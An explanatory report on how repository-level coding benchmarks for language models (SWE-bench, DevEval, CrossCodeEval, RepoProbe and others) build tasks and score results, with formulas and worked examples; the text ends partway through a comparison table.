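# Repository-level code benchmarks: single-shot tests and their multi-turn alternatives

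## What is a repository-level benchmark, and what makes it single-shot?

A repository-level benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that measures how well an AI model works inside a whole software project. A repository holds a project's source files, tests, settings and change history. The models are large language models, which learn to predict text and which companies sell as coding assistants. Researchers use the benchmarks to compare models, and companies quote the scores when they release new models.

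Depending on the benchmark, a model may have to write a missing function, answer a question about the code, translate it into another programming language, fix a reported bug or close a security hole. Most of these benchmarks give the model one complete request and check one final result. People using a coding assistant tend to ask for something, look at the result and then ask for something else. During 2025 and 2026, several research groups built benchmarks that include this back-and-forth.

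### From one function to a whole project

Function-level benchmarks are older than repository-level ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. For each problem, the model receives a function's name, its inputs and a short description that contains everything it needs to write the function. In one problem, the function must add 1 to every number in a list. Small programs called unit tests then call the function and compare its output with the right answer.

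An invented example shows what changes in a real project. Here is a function-level task, with its solution:

```python
def total(prices):
    """Return the sum of the prices, rounded to two decimals."""
    return round(sum(prices), 2)
```

And here is nearly the same job inside the code of an online shop:

```python
# file: shop/money.py
def round_price(amount, currency):
    """Round to the currency's smallest unit (cents, whole yen)."""
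    ...

# file: shop/invoice.py
def invoice_total(order):
    """Return the order's total, rounded as everywhere in the shop."""
    # the model writes this part
```

The correct answer adds up the prices and passes the sum and the order's currency to `round_price`. A model given only `invoice.py` has no evidence that `round_price` exists, so it might well round to two decimals. That works for euros but not for yen, which has no decimals.

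The same failure occurs in real projects. *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows a model completing a test for a class defined in another file. The model relied on the surrounding names and called `convert_camel_to_snake`, but the function's real name was `camel_to_snake`. It used the correct name once its input included the other file.

Such dependencies are normal. *CoderEval* (2023) found that more than 70% of functions in popular open-source Java and Python projects rely on code outside themselves, and *DevEval* (2024) counted 73.8% across 500 projects. HumanEval has no such functions. "Repository-level" means that a task requires knowledge of a whole project, or changes to it. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, defining repository-level completion and generation by the context a model uses, which includes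 other files, project structure and dependencies.

### The parts of a benchmark item

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) lists three components of a bug-fixing task: a snapshot of the repository from the time of the bug report, a description of the problem in ordinary language, and the fix that the developers submitted. Every model starts from the same snapshot and is asked to fix the described problem without seeing the developers' fix. That fix is called the reference patch, where a patch is a file that lists which lines to add and remove. Benchmark builders use the reference patch to check the task itself. If this known correct change fails the tests, something is wrong with the tests or the setup.

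The item also needs hidden tests, which run only after the model has finished, and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, tools and messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides the harness into a part that lets the model act and a part that assigns tasks and grades results. A score always reflects both the model and the harness, though the harness can matter less than one would expect. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where a model must build a complete Python library from one requirements document, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% in three harnesses.

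### Ways of scoring

The cheapest way to score code is to compare its text with a reference. Exact match gives 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they are not. Edit similarity gives partial credit. *Dataflow-Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Repository-Level Code Completion* (2024) writes it as

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(y, y^*)}{\max(|y|, |y^*|)}$$

where $y$ is the model's text, $y^*$ is the reference, the bars stand for length, and Lev counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Take the wrong function name above. Deleting 8 of its 22 characters gives the right name, so its edit similarity is 1 − 8/22, or about 0.64, although the call would crash. Meanwhile a correct solution loses marks if it uses a loop where the reference uses `sum`. Chen and colleagues found this problem in BLEU, a text-overlap score from machine translation: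 the scores of working and broken programs overlapped heavily. The damage is probably smaller in a benchmark like that of Ding and colleagues, where the missing piece averages one or two lines and there are few ways to write it.

Running the code gets round the problem, since any program that behaves correctly passes. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. Making exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c attempts that pass, and average this quantity over all problems:

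$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail. If 3 attempts out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, but it is a biased estimate that is too low on average.

A high pass@k is easy to misread. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, but the larger figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempts are correct. In a benchmark, hidden tests identify them. A developer asking for a new feature usually has no such tests, so pass@1 is the relevant figure for coding assistants. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. A model with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has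 a pass^3 of about 42%.

When a task changes an existing project, the tests have to show that the change works and that it broke nothing else. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sorts the tests by running them before and after applying the reference patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the patch and pass after it, while pass-to-pass tests pass both times. In the shop, a check that yen totals are whole numbers would be a fail-to-pass test, and a check on refunds that already worked would be a pass-to-pass test. If the model changed `round_price` itself to suit the invoices and broke those refunds, the refund test would fail. Programmers call this kind of damage a regression.

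The standard rule is all or nothing. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) spells out, a partial fix counts as a failure, exactly like a patch that causes a regression or no valid patch at all. *NL2Repo-Bench* instead reports the average share of tests that pass, and the choice makes a large difference to how a result sounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average there, 40.2%, yet it passed the full test suite for only 3 of the 104 libraries. The older Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 37.0% and completed 5. (With counts this small, the reversal could easily be luck.)

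Tests cannot settle matters of judgement, such as whether an explanation of a module is clear or a patch is readable. For these, many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers or code against written criteria. The evidence on how far to trust these judges is mixed. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on writing software specifications, two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of 852 yes-or-no criteria, and a single LLM judge agreed with a human on 89.9%. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges pick the better of two pieces of code, then altered only the wording around them. A distracting cue cut one judge's accuracy on unit tests from 77.46% to 62.51%, where chance would give 50%. The results do not really conflict, since narrow criteria probably leave a judge less room for error than an open choice between two answers, and Zhao and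 colleagues set out to sway theirs. But a benchmark that relies on a judge should report some check against human graders.

### Agent steps and user turns

Most coding assistants today are agents, meaning that the model works in a loop. It reads a file, runs a command, looks at the output and decides what to do next. Each such action is an agent step. A user turn is one message to the model from a person or from a program that simulates a user. An agent can take any number of steps between two user turns.

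The literature often uses the word "turn" for both an agent's steps and a user's messages. *NL2Repo-Bench* reports an average of 181.6 "interaction turns" for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all after a single instruction with no further human input. Anthropic likewise illustrates a "multi-turn" evaluation with a coding agent that receives one task and some tools. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference most clearly because it ran the same 75 tasks in two forms. With the complete request up front, GPT 5.5 took an average of 108.6 steps in response to one message. In the interactive form, a session contained about seven user messages.

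Papers use different terms for benchmarks in which the model may take a hundred steps but gets only one request. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Benchmark for Repository-Oriented Long-Horizon Conversational Context Management*, call them single-shot. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, call them multi-turn with respect to the environment (the files, the terminal, the tests) and say that the user's request stays fixed. In this report, single-shot means that the model gets one fixed request and only the final result counts, however many steps the model takes. Multi-turn means that the user takes several turns, making requests, corrections or asking questions during the work.

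An advantage of this usage is that a benchmark stays in the same class when the models change. The models that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 received a bug report and some files, and wrote a patch in a single response. An agent may now take a hundred steps on the same report, but it still gets no further messages from the person who wrote it.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn work with language models, put a related distinction into symbols. Let $h_t$ be the history of the exchange up to turn $t$ and $r_t$ the model's response. A test is interactive if the next input depends on that response:

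$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)$$

In a static test, the histories are fixed in advance, and nothing the model writes changes what comes later. A terminal partly meets the interactive condition, because its output depends on the command the agent typed, but a single-shot test still fixes the user's part of the input. In some multi-turn tests, every user message is also written beforehand, while in others the next message responds to what the model has just done.

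### The same task in both kinds of test

In the online shop example, the request in a single-shot test might be to add a function `invoice_total` to `shop/invoice.py` that sums the prices of an order's lines, leaves out refunded lines and rounds with the shop's own rounding function. The agent lists the files, searches for "round", opens `money.py`, writes the function and runs the project's existing tests. It learns from an error that `round_price` also needs a currency, corrects the call, runs the tests again and stops. The harness then runs the hidden tests and records a pass or a fail.

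In a single-shot benchmark, nobody answers if the agent stops to ask a question. On *NL2Repo-Bench*, GPT-5 ended 84.5% of its runs without declaring the work finished, typically because it had stopped to wait for the user's go-ahead. Under single-shot rules that is a failure, whether or not it is a good habit in an assistant.

In a multi-turn test, the user says much less at first, only that invoices need a total. The agent writes a function that rounds to two decimals. The user replies that yen amounts should have no decimals, and that the shop already has a function for this. Once the agent has fixed that, the user asks it to leave out refunded lines, then in the next message asks for refunds to appear as negative amounts instead. The agent has to find the existing rounding function, as in the single-shot test, but it also has to revise its own code three times and keep track of which instructions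 still hold.

A multi-turn benchmark can run cumulative tests after each round, checking the new requirement together with every earlier one still in force. In the shop's last round, a test for negative amounts replaces the test that refunded lines are absent, and the yen test stays. If the agent rewrote the function and went back to two decimals, the yen test would fail and reveal the regression in that round. A single check at the end could find the same fault but wouldn't show when it arose. Not every multi-turn benchmark tests each round. Raghavendra and colleagues grade only the final code, by the original task's rules.

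Hiring developers to play the user in every run would be slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a simulated user, a language model that requests, corrects and accepts work. Long sessions are also limited by the context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Every message, file and test log takes up room in the window, and when it fills up, early instructions may be lost.

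### How Liu and colleagues sort the benchmarks

Liu and colleagues divide single-shot repository-level benchmarks into five types of task:

- code generation, where the model writes new code for a project
- code understanding, where it answers questions about a project
- code translation, from one programming language to another
- issue resolving, where it fixes a reported bug or adds a requested feature
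- vulnerability detection and repair, which concerns security flaws

They sort the multi-turn benchmarks into three groups by the ability they test: following instructions over several turns, using tools over several turns, and generating code or answering questions in stages.

Liu and colleagues rightly call this second grouping rough. The five single-shot types differ in what the model has to produce, whereas the three multi-turn groups differ in which skill they were designed to test, and a realistic session needs all three skills. The agent in the shop, for example, followed instructions, used a terminal and revised its code in stages. The classification dates from March 2026, before Raghavendra and colleagues and Wu and colleagues published benchmarks that combine all three skills in a single session.

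## How are code generation, understanding and translation tested in one shot?

Generated code is the easiest of the three to check because a test can run it. An explanation of how a project works can't be run, and a translated project runs only once all its parts fit together.

### Generation: deleting code and asking for it back

Benchmark builders usually make a generation task by deleting a piece of code from a working project and having the model write the missing code. The deleted code serves as the reference answer. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this method to build a benchmark called RepoEval, in which the deleted code is a single line, a call to a function defined in the project, or a whole function body of 3 to 30 lines.

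Many lines in a project use nothing from other files, so a gap in a random place may test very little. Ding and colleagues therefore built CrossCodeEval from gaps that need another file. Their program replaces everything a source file imports from the same project with empty classes. A static analyser, which checks code without running it, then lists the names that are now undefined. In the online shop, `round_price` would be undefined in `invoice.py`, so the line that calls it could become a task. The gap starts at a random point before the name and ends at the end of the statement.

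Ding and colleagues kept only the first use of each name in a file, because a model could copy later uses from the first. They also gave every task to a small model that saw only the current file and threw out the tasks it got exactly right (fewer than 10%).

The models of 2023 could take in only a few thousand tokens, far less than a whole project. In a step called retrieval, a search program therefore picked snippets from other files that resembled the code just before the gap, and the model received them along with the current file. The code before a gap may not resemble the code that belongs in it, so Zhang and colleagues searched a second time with the model's first attempt as part of the search text. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 40.6% of lines exactly right with the current file alone, 55.3% after one search and 56.8% after two. Searching with the correct answer, which no real tool could do, gave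 57.8%, so better search text could have improved the result only slightly.

CrossCodeEval was harder. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, got 8.8% of the Python statements exactly right when given only the current file, 15.7% with retrieval, and 21.0% when the retrieval search used the correct answer. These scores are outdated, but the newest results also show a gain from seeing the relevant other files.

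Both benchmarks score how a model fills short gaps by comparing its text with the original code. Ding and colleagues added a second score that compares only the names in the code, such as those of functions and variables. With retrieval, the model CodeGen2.5 reproduced the whole Python statement in 14.5% of cases and got all the names right in 23.0%. Some of that difference probably comes from working code that was written differently.

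### From comparing text to running tests

A longer gap can be filled correctly in more ways, so Zhang and colleagues checked function bodies by running the projects' existing unit tests. Tests are slow and each project needs a working installation, so they chose a separate set of smaller projects that were easy to set up. This gave them 373 function bodies, compared with 3,200 lines and calls.

*CoderEval* and *DevEval* use tests for every task. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) describes a CoderEval task as a function signature (its name and inputs), a description, a reference solution and unit tests, all of which run in one Docker environment. Docker packages software with everything it needs, so the tests should behave the same on any machine. The tasks cover six levels of dependence on surrounding code. *TICoder* (2026) reports that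 CoderEval has 230 Python tasks from 43 projects and 230 Java tasks from 10.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Projects | Languages | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoEval, lines and calls | 3,200 | 8 | Python | text |
| RepoEval, function bodies | 373 | 6 | Python | tests |
| CrossCodeEval | 9,928 | 1,002 | Python, Java, TypeScript, C# | text |
| *CoderEval* | 460 | 53 | Python, Java | tests |
| *DevEval* | 1,825 | 115 | Python | tests |

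EvoCodeBench (2024) is a smaller relative of DevEval. *DependEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists it as having 25 projects in one language. "Evo" stands for "evolving", because the benchmark's builders planned to add newer projects over time so that models would be less likely to have seen the code in training. It is unrelated to EvoCode-Bench, the multi-turn test from 2026.

Requiring tests that run also narrows what a benchmark can cover. DevEval started with 590,365 functions from popular Python projects, but only 3,764, under 1%, had tests that would run. Thirteen developers then spent about 674 hours writing descriptions of the functions, because the original comments were often too vague to work from. They also listed each function's dependencies. The final selection matches 500 real projects in the share of functions that depend on other project code, but not in how well tested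 the code is, because functions without tests were excluded.

### One DevEval task in full

*DevEval* presents as its worked example a function from IMAPClient, a Python library for reading mailboxes on a mail server. The task has six parts:

- the signature, `def namespace(self)`
- a requirement in English: ask the server for the account's namespaces (its groups of mail folders) and return three elements, for personal, other and shared folders, each either empty or a list of prefixes and separators
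- the rest of the repository
- the developers' own version of the function
- a list of the project code that this version uses
- the tests

The model receives the first three. In the test, a mock mail server returns one personal folder with the prefix `&AP8-.` and nothing for the other two groups. The function must return the prefix as `ÿ.`, because the mail protocol encodes the letter ÿ as `&AP8-`. The requirement mentions a conversion to "the desired format" but not this encoding. The project has a decoding function, `decode_utf7`, in another file, and a setting that turns the decoding on or off. A model that returned the prefix unchanged would fail the test, even though its code would satisfy a fair reading of the requirement.

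To score an answer, the harness finds the lines where the function's body used to be, puts the model's code there, runs the tests and then restores the original, as *DevEval*'s documentation explains. The main score is pass@k. A second score, Recall@k, measures how much of the right project code the model used:

$$\text{Recall@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le k} \frac{|R \cap P_i|}{|R|}\right]$$

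Here $R$ is the set of project elements on the reference list, $P_i$ is the set that the model's $i$-th attempt uses, and the bars count elements. The list for `namespace` has five entries, so an attempt that uses four of them scores 0.8. A model could write its own decoder, pass the test and still lose recall, which makes this a measure of reuse and not of correctness. (The developers' version also calls a helper named `to_unicode` that is missing from the list, so the score is approximate in any case.)

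A model can fail to use the right code even when that code is in its input. In a failed task from *DevEval*, GPT-3.5 had to write a function that opens a connection to an Amazon service. It called `create_connection`, which doesn't exist. The real function, `connect`, was in its input, about 900 lines further up. The model in Ding and colleagues' example also used a wrong name, but it had never seen the right one.

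In this format, somebody has already decided that the project needs the function, what its name and inputs are, which file it belongs in and what it should return. In the shop example, the model would receive "invoices need a total" as `invoice_total(order)` with a paragraph of explanation. The model also fills in only one function body, so it has little opportunity to break anything else. These limits are reasonable for a test of code writing, but they leave out much of what a developer and an assistant would have to work out together. Liu and colleagues later reused DevEval's tasks inside long conversations in a benchmark called LoCoEval.

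### Newer scores on DevEval

In 2024, GPT-4 passed 17.0% of *DevEval*'s tasks on the first attempt when it was given only the function's signature and requirement. It passed 48.2% when it was also given the code above the function in the same file, and 53.8% with the code above and below. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores in *Rivet*. GPT-5 scored 58.9% when run as an agent, and the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 66.3% with their retrieval method.

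The set-ups differ, so these scores don't establish that progress was slow over the two years. GPT-4 was told which file the function belonged in, whereas Pan and colleagues' method has to find the place itself and can pass on at most 4,000 or 8,000 tokens of project code. In the run closest to the 2024 experiment, GPT-5-mini received up to 4,000 tokens of the code around the gap and passed 53.6%, almost exactly GPT-4's score. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5-mini is among the strongest models of late 2026, so these results don't show the most that current models could do.

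Part of the shortfall may come from the benchmark. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) reports that 209 of the 1,825 reference solutions failed their own tests on its authors' machines because DevEval, unlike CoderEval, has no packaged environment. The paper counts all 209 as failures for every method, so a perfect model would score 88.5%. Comparisons within such a paper are still fair, but the highest possible score may differ between papers. Requirements that omit something the tests check, as in the mail example, could lower scores further, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

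Pan and colleagues' experiments are more informative about retrieval than about models. Their method first ranks files by shared words, related vocabulary and which files import which. It then follows imports, calls and settings from the top six files to other code, and shortens snippets to their signatures when space runs out. Removing the link-following step lowered the pass rate by an average of 16.8 points across two benchmarks and four models. Doubling the space for the best competing method gained only 2.4 points.

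The results in *MRCoder* (2026) support the same conclusion. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder passed 24.4% of CoderEval's tasks with no retrieved snippets. With ordinary retrieval, it passed 37.0% with five snippets and 33.5% with ten, so extra code evidently does harm if it is the wrong code. On DevEval, the same model scored no higher than 19.9% with any method. Readers therefore need to know the model, the retrieval method and the amount of context to interpret a DevEval score.

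### Understanding: where does the answer key come from?

A question such as "why does the shop round prices in a separate file?" has no test suite to check the answer. Benchmark builders have tried three sources for the answer key: the structure of the code, a written reference answer, and the result of running the program.

Du and colleagues took the first route with DependEval, which draws on 2,683 repositories in eight languages and has three tasks. In the first, the model must order a set of files so that each file comes after the files it uses. For the shop, the answer is `money.py`, then `invoice.py`. The harness requires an exact match. In the second, the model reads a description of a project and its files and works out which files should use which. The model is scored by F1, which combines the share of its proposed links that are right with the share of the real links that it found.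 In the third, the model adds a feature across two to four files, and an LLM judge compares the result with a reference that GPT-4o wrote and people corrected.

The best open model of up to 14 billion parameters, Phi-4, averaged 30.7% over the three tasks. Its scores for ordering files ranged from 31.1% in Java to 62.3% in JavaScript. In the results table, two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder have identical scores in all 24 columns but averages of 13.3% and 26.7%. The scores average 13.3%, so the row with the 26.7% average is probably a copying error.

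An answer key from code structure is cheap and objective, but few developers ask for a list of files in order. LongCodeU and LoCoBench, both from 2025, have a similar limitation. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RepoProbe*, group them with tests of whether a model can find the relevant code in a very long input and reason about it. LongCodeU uses real repositories. LoCoBench uses material that a language model generated, which gives its builders control over length and difficulty at some cost in realism. (Its successor, LoCoBench-Agent, adds tools and many turns.)

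SWE-QA's questions are closer to what developers ask about real Python repositories, such as what a piece of code is for and how parts in different files work together. The model answers in prose, and an LLM judge compares the answer with a reference answer to the question and scores it on five scales. These scores can vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues applied this method to one answer by Claude Opus 4.5, the same judge gave it 50% in one run and 90% in another. The judge treated an extra claim as a contradiction of the reference in the first run and as a useful elaboration in the second.

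RepoProbe replaces the scales with a checklist. Yang and colleagues collected 5,233 answered threads from GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to software projects, and cut them down to 500 questions about 50 projects in 15 languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each accepted answer into one to four facts that a good reply must contain. The facts are worth nine points in total, and clarity is worth one more. For each fact, the judge must write down its reasons before choosing from a few permitted scores. Human reviewers rejected more than half of the candidate questions they saw, mostly because a model could answer them without looking at the project, so question sets that no human has reviewed may contain many questions with the same flaw.

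The checklist made the judge's scores more consistent. Over five runs, the standard deviation fell from 2.9 to 1.7 points for GPT-5.2, from 3.5 to 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 3.3 to 2.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. Yang and colleagues say the checklist cut the error by more than half, which is true for Opus but not for the other two. They also compare the judge only with itself. A judge can be consistently wrong, so a comparison with human graders would have been more convincing.

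GPT-5.2 came first of 20 models with 62.7%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 62.1%. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 60.4%. All the models scored much higher for clarity than for factual accuracy. GPT-5.2, for example, earned 84.7% of the clarity points and 60.3% of the points for facts. In one failure, a user asked for a setting to change where a program saved its logs. The actual problem was that Windows didn't let the program create a symbolic link, a pointer to another file, and the maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead. GPT-5.2 wrote a detailed plan for the new setting and got none of the four points for the root cause and its fix.

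The model may not have deserved a zero there. It answered the question as asked, though a person might have replied, "What goes wrong with the current location?" RepoProbe doesn't allow for that reply. Its tasks keep the opening question and the accepted answer but omit the discussion in between, and for 225 of the 500 tasks, a model added material from linked pages to the text. This makes each question answerable in one turn, which the original may not have been.

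The third source of answers is the program itself. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) introduced RepoReason, in which the model predicts a value that a test checks. Tests contain assertions, which are statements that must be true for the test to pass, such as `assert len(cache) == 5`. RepoReason hides the 5, and the model has to work it out by tracing what happens to the cache through all the functions involved. The model may read files but not run them.

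A model may well have seen the original test in training, so the builders change it first:

1. A language model renames variables, removes comments and alters the input data, but keeps the same sequence of calls to the library.
2. The changed test prints its values instead of checking them.
3. The builders run it and record what it prints.
4. The recorded values go into new assertions, which must pass when the test runs again.
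5. The value in an assertion is hidden, and the model has to supply it.

A language model helped to write the questions, but the answer key comes from running the code. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus got 73.2% right on the original tests and 61.0% on the changed ones. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to memorised answers. Memorisation probably explains most of it, but the changed code is also harder to read because it has no comments and uses unfamiliar names, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

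Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result on the 2,492 tasks, with 67.0% overall and 47.4% on the hard ones. GPT-5.2 scored 56.9% and 30.9%. About 40% of the tasks come from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library on which every model did worst or close to it, so the overall scores depend heavily on SymPy's large share. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the number of separate inputs that determine a value. Most models fell below 40% accuracy when a value depended on more than 20 inputs. Over all tasks, however, the correlation between the number of inputs and accuracy was only −0.16 to −0.23, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

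GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2 are the two models tested on both RepoProbe and RepoReason. GPT-5.2 led by 16.8 points on RepoProbe but only 2.1 on RepoReason. The harnesses also differ, but such a large change in the gap suggests that explaining a project and tracing its execution are separate skills, which a single "code understanding" score would hide.

### Translation: the project must build first

In repository-level translation, the model receives a project in one programming language and has to produce a working equivalent in another. The project's existing tests can be used to check the translation, since the new program should behave like the original. Before the tests can run, they have to be available in the new language and the translated project has to build.

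Building means turning source files into a program that can run. In languages such as Java, C# and Rust, a compiler checks that all the parts fit together, and one error can stop the build of everything that depends on the faulty part. Suppose a model translates the shop into Rust and gets 49 of 50 functions right, but in the last one it passes text where a number is required. The build fails, so no test runs and the model scores zero, the same as a model that got all 50 wrong. Until the project builds, its tests can't show which parts of the translation are correct.

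RepoTransBench, from 2024, asks the model to translate a whole repository and uses tests to check whether the translation works. RustRepoTrans, from the same year, asks it to translate one function from C, Java or Python into Rust, along with the dependencies it needs. The function has to work inside an existing Rust project, so a build failure points to the new function. But the model doesn't have to design the structure of the translated project, which may be the hardest part of a real migration.

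*Skeleton-Guided-Translation* (2025) translates a whole Java project to C# in two steps. The method first translates a skeleton, which has all the project's files, classes and function signatures but no working code inside the functions. The model then fills in the functions. Because the signatures are fixed, the same C# tests fit every model's translation. The benchmark also scores each test separately, so in the shop example, a model with 49 correct functions could still get credit for the tests that don't use the broken fiftieth.

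*RealBench* (2026) uses a similar idea for the related task of generating whole repositories from requirements and a design. It reports separately how much of the code is complete, how much of it runs and what share of the tests pass. It also gives separate scores for meeting the requirements and following the design. Partial credit distinguishes repositories that nearly work from those that are far from working. It shouldn't replace the pass rate for complete projects, since a company can't use a shop if its invoices don't work.

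It is unclear whether any repository-level translation benchmark has user turns. None of the three multi-turn groups that Liu and colleagues described in March 2026 is for translation, which suggests a gap but doesn't prove one. A test that returns compiler errors to the model would not fill that gap, because the errors come from the environment, not a user. A user would have many decisions to make during a translation, such as which library should replace one that the new language lacks, or whether to keep an old bug that customers rely on.

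## How are issue resolution and vulnerability repair tested in one shot?

An issue is a bug report or feature request filed with a software project. Developers usually respond with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the maintainers review and then merge into the project. If the pull request also includes a test for the bug, the project's history contains everything needed for a benchmark item. SWE-bench collects such cases, and most later issue-resolution benchmarks are variations on it.

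### From bug fix to benchmark item

Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and turned them into test items in five steps:

1. They kept the pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (signalled by a phrase like "fixes #24") and that changed at least one test file. This left 11,407.
2. They copied the issue's title and description, plus any comments from before the developer's first change. Later comments might give the solution away.
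3. They restored the repository to its state just before the fix.
4. They split the developer's changes in two. Changes to test files became the hidden tests, and everything else became the reference patch.
5. They sorted the tests into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass, and dropped any item without at least one fail-to-pass test.

After the last step, 2,294 items remained, 850 of them from Django, a framework for building websites. The harness applies the model's patch and runs both groups of tests, and an issue counts as resolved only if every test passes. The score is the percentage of issues resolved.

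The average item pairs a 195-word issue with a 438,000-line project, and its reference patch adds or removes about 33 lines. A median of 51 tests per item check that existing features still work. There is less evidence that the bug is gone, since 60% of the items have just one fail-to-pass test.

The best model in the first experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues when a search program chose which files it saw. It resolved 4.8% when it received exactly the files the developers had edited, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

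### One item from start to finish

The item django-11099 comes from Django's bug tracker, where Grosse reported a fault in the pattern that Django uses to check usernames (*UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*). The pattern should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, the `$` that marks the end of a pattern also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with a line break.

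The reference patch makes the same small change in two places:

```python
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'     # before
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'    # after: \Z matches only at the very end
```

A fail-to-pass test could check that Django rejects a username ending in a line break, and a pass-to-pass test could check that it still accepts ordinary usernames.

Grosse had suggested a pattern that began with `\A` instead of `^`. According to a later comment on the report, the two behave identically here, and the developer kept `^`. A model that copied Grosse's version would therefore pass the tests even though its text differs from the reference.

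The model has to do little more than copy in this case, because Grosse also explained the cause and named the file. The item is easy but not unusual. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, a later selection that includes this one, have fixes that change only one or two lines.

### What the successors changed

Some of the original items were close to impossible. In scikit-learn-14520, a user of a machine-learning library reports that a function ignores its `copy` parameter and asks whether they have missed something. The issue doesn't mention a warning, but the hidden test passes only if the function warns that `copy` is deprecated, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request.

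OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to try to remove such items. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 items for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers judged each item separately, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the items for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the items and drew the 500 in Verified from the rest.

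GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of Verified, compared with 16% of the full SWE-bench. Removing impossible tasks must account for part of this gain, because although Verified has fewer long tasks, scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. The research group Epoch AI points out the drawback that the remaining tasks have clearly written issues and unambiguous solutions. At work, a developer given one of the vague issues that were removed could have asked what it meant.

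Multi-SWE-bench (2025) extends the format beyond Python, with 1,632 items in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The scoring rule is the same, but the harness has to build each project with the tools of its language. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) tests one agent on Verified and on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. It reports the two results separately because the benchmarks have different tasks and competitors.

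Setting up projects by hand is slow, so several groups have automated it. In *SWE-Factory* (2025), agents running GPT-4.1-mini produced 269 valid items from 671 issues, at an average of $0.045 per item. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) has 11,133 items from 3,971 repositories in 11 languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36.2% of a 1,782-item subset within ten attempts. Human reviewers found faulty tasks in the original SWE-bench, so it is hard to tell how much of this low score is due to faulty tasks rather than difficult ones.

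SWE-bench-Live (2025) uses recent issues because a model can't have learned the fix for an issue that appeared after its training ended. Its first release has 1,319 tasks from issues created since 2024, and it has an automated process for adding more. SWE-rebench (2025) takes a similar approach, and its comparison with SWE-bench Verified suggests that some models' Verified scores benefit from exposure to the tasks. An issue from 2025 may still be in the training data of a model trained in 2026, so scores on these benchmarks should be reported with the dates of both the tasks and the model's training data.

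Jimenez and colleagues looked for the same effect in 2023 and found little. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of issues from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones. But it resolved so few issues overall that the comparison had little chance of detecting an effect.

SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks. Deng and colleagues excluded trivial edits, and the reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The 1,865 tasks are split into a public set of 731, a commercial set of 276 from start-ups' private code, and a secret set of 858 that the builders can later use to check whether models have been tuned to the public tasks. All the projects outside the commercial set have licences that require derived software to stay open. Deng and colleagues expect companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons, but the licences are at most a deterrent because the code is still on the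 public internet.

Pro also gives the model more information. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where necessary, specified the names of the functions and classes that the tests call. For the online shop from earlier, that would mean stating that the new function must be called `invoice_total` and must leave out refunded lines. Deng and colleagues say openly that this tests whether a model can carry out a detailed request and not whether it can resolve an ambiguous one. (Raghavendra and colleagues later reused tasks from Pro in an interactive benchmark.)

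| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 | Python | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 500 | Python | people removed unfair items |
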